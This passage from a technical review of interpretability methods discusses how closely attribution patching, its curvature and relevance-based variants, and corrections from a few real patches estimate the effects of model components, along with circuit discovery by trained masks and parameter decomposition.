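| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | – | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | – | 57.0 | 56.9 |

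Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the error of attribution patching was between 7% and 69%. It was largest for factual recall, where Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompt by replacing one token with a random one. Random tokens alone can't explain this, since Zhang and Wang also used them in the task with years, where Gemma-2-2B had its smallest error. Attribution patching was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In Gemma-2-2B, its estimates for factual recall were off by half the range, but their rank correlation with the true effects (Kendall's tau) was 0.72.

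A ranking that is good overall can still place an important component too low. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest effect on the two-names task. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Adding the curvature term raised it to 12th.

The errors for facts are puzzling, because averaging the slope along the path should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. For Gemma-2-2B, two different ways of following the path left nearly the same error, about 41%. Similarly, on the two-names task in Pythia-410M, averaging over 35 steps left an error of about 18%, no better than averaging over 10. An error that doesn't shrink with smaller steps probably isn't due to the linear approximation alone. Very sharp changes along the path, or a mismatch between the activation that was patched and the one whose slope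 was used, could produce such an error.

Agreement can also vary greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and measured effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, not significantly different from zero. When the instructions differed in a direction, the estimated effect in π0.5 was large and positive, but the effect measured by patching was negative.

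Relevance patching aims to improve the estimate without following a path, by replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network by its own rules. *RelP* (2025) tests it on the two-names task in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching's scores agreed with real patching better than attribution patching's did, particularly for the running sum and the outputs of MLP blocks. These include the large activations for which Nanda expected a linear approximation to fail.

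### Curvature, or a few real patches

The curvature term in the table repeats the step from skeletonization to Optimal Brain Damage. Write δ for the change that the patch makes to the activation, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to that activation:

estimated change in m = δ · ∂m/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

Le Cun and colleagues had to ignore the off-diagonal terms. Here an extra backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing H, so the estimate includes all the interactions within the patched part.

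The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. The whole-network correction reduced the error by between 4% and 92% in thirteen of the fourteen cases. In the other case, Pythia-410M on the two-names task, it doubled the error because the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. Using five smaller steps reduced the error to 18.0%, below the 22.3% of plain attribution patching.

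However, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the correction, whereas patching a head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Checking a doubtful estimate by patching that head therefore takes less computation than correcting it.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use the extra computation to run real patches. They noticed that the errors of attribution patching on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of parts, takes the median error and adds it to the estimate for every untested part. If the sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.40, it would add 0.04, so the extreme value of 0.40 would not distort the correction. The method uses the remaining computation to patch the parts with the largest estimates.

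With 256 real patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the method lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. It also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In a test on GPT-2, four parts accounted for 80% of the total error, and their estimates were wrong in the same direction on new prompts. Averaging over more prompts can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. To estimate a part's average effect over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure its typical error on a few prompts and use it to correct the average over the others. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual recall in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

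### Circuits and trained masks

More accurate estimates for single parts don't necessarily give more faithful circuits, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method meant to find more faithful circuits by changing how gradients pass through the softmax and normalization. It estimated the effects of single heads significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They don't count this against GIM, since it has a different purpose.

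*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits by their faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask did best at locating circuits. A mask has one gate for each part or edge, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's behaviour. Michel and colleagues mention an early version of mask training by Voita and colleagues, who pruned attention heads by gradient descent on the gates.

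Skeletonization computes the gradient with respect to the gates once, with every gate open, whereas training a mask recomputes it as the gates close. The trained mask therefore reflects how the model behaves with many parts missing.

Parameter decomposition went through a similar change in 2025. Its goal is to split a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used a gradient estimate to choose these few. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, trains a function to predict how far each component can shrink on a given input, and tests the predictions during training by shrinking components at random within the predicted limits.

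A trained mask doesn't measure the effect of removing each part. If two parts are duplicates, training can close the gate on either one and leave the other open, and chance may decide which. The part with the closed gate then looks useless, although the intact model used both.

Gradient estimates of circuits also vary by chance. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 study by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, which found that the path-averaged form of edge attribution patching was unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on *MIB*, supports this indirectly. Combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in the competition. Some of the error in individual circuits is therefore probably chance variation, which averaging over prompts and methods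 can reduce.
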